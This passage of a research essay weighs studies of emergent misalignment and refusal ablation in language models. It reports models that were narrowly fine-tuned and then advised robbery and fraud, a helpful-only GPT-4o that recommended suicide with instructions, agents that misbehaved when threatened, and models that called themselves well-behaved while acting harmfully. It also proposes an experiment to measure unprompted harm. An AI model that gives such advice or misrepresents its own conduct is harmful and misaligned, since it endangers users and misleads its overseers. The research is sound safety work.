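In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field. They asked it 44 questions unrelated to the training. In one case, a user said they needed money quickly, and a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not behave this way.

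This comes closer to supporting the release account, because the user asked for money and not for a crime. But it doesn't show that the training removed a restraint. The OpenAI team repeated the experiment with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which they had trained never to refuse a request. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. If the bad advice worked mainly by removing refusal, it should have had little effect on a model that almost never refused. When the team instead rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the helpful-only version did become more misaligned than the ordinary one, so safety training may offer some protection in that setting.

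### Released or created

The bad character may have been in the model before it was corrupted. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a tool trained on activity from ordinary pretraining text to break GPT-4o's activity into components, as Joad and colleagues did for refusals. One component, which they call the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the corrupted models behave better. The results with rewards also suggest that the character was already there, since a reward is just a score and contains far too little information to describe a villain. It also took just 120 examples of secure code to undo the damage in a model corrupted by insecure code.

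Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open models. Strengthening a single component produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning a model on human-written documents about bad characters did not reliably corrupt it, but question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did corrupt it. Apparently, the training had to connect bad conduct with the model's own role in answering people.

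Stories about evil AI don't seem to be essential either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the material about AI in four models' pretraining data. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on bad advice, including one pretrained on filtered data and one pretrained on extra material about well-behaved AI. This counts against the idea that narrow training brings out a rogue AI character learned during pretraining, though the filtered data may still have included stories about human villains.

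Other evidence suggests that narrow training damages a model as well as redirecting it. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to play 100 characters and fill in a moral questionnaire as each of them, on a scale from 0 to 5. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 per cent of its answers. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it did so for 73 per cent, and its answers as the same character became less consistent. The model had become worse at keeping characters distinct and nuanced, although it showed no clear loss on a test of general knowledge. Fine-tuning on secure code also raised extreme answers, to 48 per cent, so fine-tuning of any kind caused much of the damage.

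The corrupted models don't all have the same personality. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model on six datasets. Some of the resulting models produced harmful answers but described themselves as well-behaved and rejected their own harmful outputs, while others described their conduct accurately.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, measured models' stated intentions before and after. They gave GPT-4.1 models hypothetical choices and scored the answers from 0 (always the harmless option) to 1 (always the harmful one). They also scored the harmfulness of the models' worst replies to provocative prompts.

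| Training stage | Stated harmful intentions | Harmfulness of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before narrow training | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| After wrong answers to trivia questions | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| After retraining on the right answers | 0.09 | 0.43 |

A score of zero beforehand suggests that the intention was created rather than released, although a model with a well-hidden intention would also score zero. The last row gives a reason to be cautious about calling these answers intentions at all. Retraining nearly eliminated them, but the replies remained much more harmful than at first, so the stated intention can't have been the only cause of the harmful replies.

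On balance, the model seems to have learned to represent bad characters during pretraining, and narrow training then made bad conduct its usual way of answering. There is little evidence that it was inclined to volunteer harm before that training. In clinical terms, this is closer to a stronger urge or a new behaviour than to a lost restraint.

### Lessons from models with artificial aphasia

Several research groups have tried to reproduce aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, in language models. They have worked out better than most how to compare a damaged model with a patient, though their work isn't about misconduct.

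Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set some weights to zero in five small models. They used the same scale to score over 112,000 model outputs and 6,000 samples of human language for symptoms of aphasia. Five sixths of the human samples came from people with aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared in the models, but in very different proportions.

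| Symptom | Human samples | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Drifting off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repeating in a loop | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The symptoms also didn't cluster as they do in patients. In a smaller set checked by experts, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model outputs did. Someone who looked only for drifting off topic would have found the models and patients strikingly similar. The comparison between refusal ablation and disinhibition usually rests on one symptom too. A patient with bvFTD may be apathetic, cold and greedy for sweets as well as rude, and there is no reason to expect that combination from a model that has lost its refusals.

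Roll and colleagues varied the amount of damage, chose different weights at random, and replaced weights with averages instead of zeros to ensure the results didn't depend on one crude method. They say explicitly that the models do not have clinical aphasia and that the study does not match parts of a model to parts of the brain.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows why random damage is an important control. The researchers switched off parts of a model until its retelling of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, resembled a type of aphasia. They then tried to reverse the damage by removing a direction associated with that type. The aphasia-like speech disappeared in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction had the same effect in 50 or 51. Nearly all the "cured" models were producing scrambled text that no patient would produce,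 which the researchers could tell because they had made scrambled text a separate category from the start.

The type of aphasia rarely carried over to new tasks either. Lesions meant to imitate two particular types damaged language in general, but they produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. A behaviour that appears only on the prompts used to find it is weak evidence of a lasting disposition.

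Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, report a closer match. Using their own patented method, they trained a program to predict the location of a stroke patient's brain damage from the patient's errors, then gave it the errors of a damaged language model. They compared the predicted damage with the real damage of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. The match was better than chance, estimated from randomly picked patients, in 67 per cent of the picture-naming conditions and 68.3 per cent of the sentence-completion conditions.

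Even this needs another control. If the program works for patients, it should predict roughly the right damage for any set of errors that resembles some patients' errors, even an invented set. Running invented error profiles through it would show how much of the match depends on the language model. Fridriksson and colleagues claim only that the errors of people and models correspond to some extent, not that people and models share a mechanism.

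### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether refusal ablation releases a drive, researchers should observe the altered model when nobody asks it for anything harmful. They could compare three versions of one chat model: the intact model, one with its refusal direction removed, and one with a random direction removed. They should choose the random direction so that removing it disturbs the model's activity about as much as removing the refusal direction does.

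All three versions would get the same ordinary work, such as planning a journey, repairing a program or answering a week of email. Some tasks should include an opportunity for harm, such as a file of passwords that the model doesn't need. Raters who don't know which version they are reading would count insults, sabotage, theft and dangerous advice. They would also record whether the model returns to a harmful course after the user changes the subject or something blocks it.

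| If removing refusal | Harm in ordinary tasks | After an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| releases a drive | Higher than in both other versions | The model returns to the harmful course |
| releases instruction-following | About the same as in the intact model | The model does the next task |
| merely damages the model | Higher in both altered versions | Errors recur without a consistent aim |

A finding of no extra harm would mean little unless the test could have detected it. *The Pain Axis* (2026), which removed directions linked to expressions of distress, makes a similar point. Its models showed no distress on neutral prompts, so removing the direction could not visibly reduce it. A fourth model, trained on bad advice so that it volunteers harm, would show whether the tasks and raters can detect it. The test also needs enough tasks. If an altered model did something harmful once in 1,000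 tasks on average, a trial of 1,000 tasks would miss it 37 per cent of the time, and a trial of 3,000 would miss it 5 per cent.

Several studies have carried out part of this design. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared removing the refusal direction with removing a random one, and set aside results where at least a quarter of the output had degenerated. But it used harmful requests, so it measured compliance. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) studied refusals of political questions in five models, using random, sentiment and formality directions as controls. It also found that removing a direction too strongly made one model incoherent, so the strength needs to be chosen carefully.

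*AM-Bench* (2026) supplies a baseline for intact models. It tested ten leading models as agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. Some misbehaved often when a scenario included a threat to them and an opportunity to act on it, but all had misbehavior rates near zero when both were absent. Running the same scenarios on an open model with and without its refusal direction would show whether refusal contributes to the near-zero rate.

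The closest thing to evidence for the release account comes from the helpful-only version of GPT-4o. Before any training on bad advice, 7 per cent of its answers to the 44 questions were misaligned. In about half of those, a user had asked how to handle a problem in life, and the model recommended suicide and gave instructions. Most of the others were unsolicited insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The model lacked ordinary refusals and produced this harm without being asked for it, so the release account deserves consideration.

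But the harm was confined to a few areas that closely match what OpenAI had trained the model to provide, including cruel insults and instructions for self-harm. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI think the model generalised from that training. Removing the refusal direction from an ordinary chat model, which never had that training, would separate the effects of losing refusal from the effects of the training.
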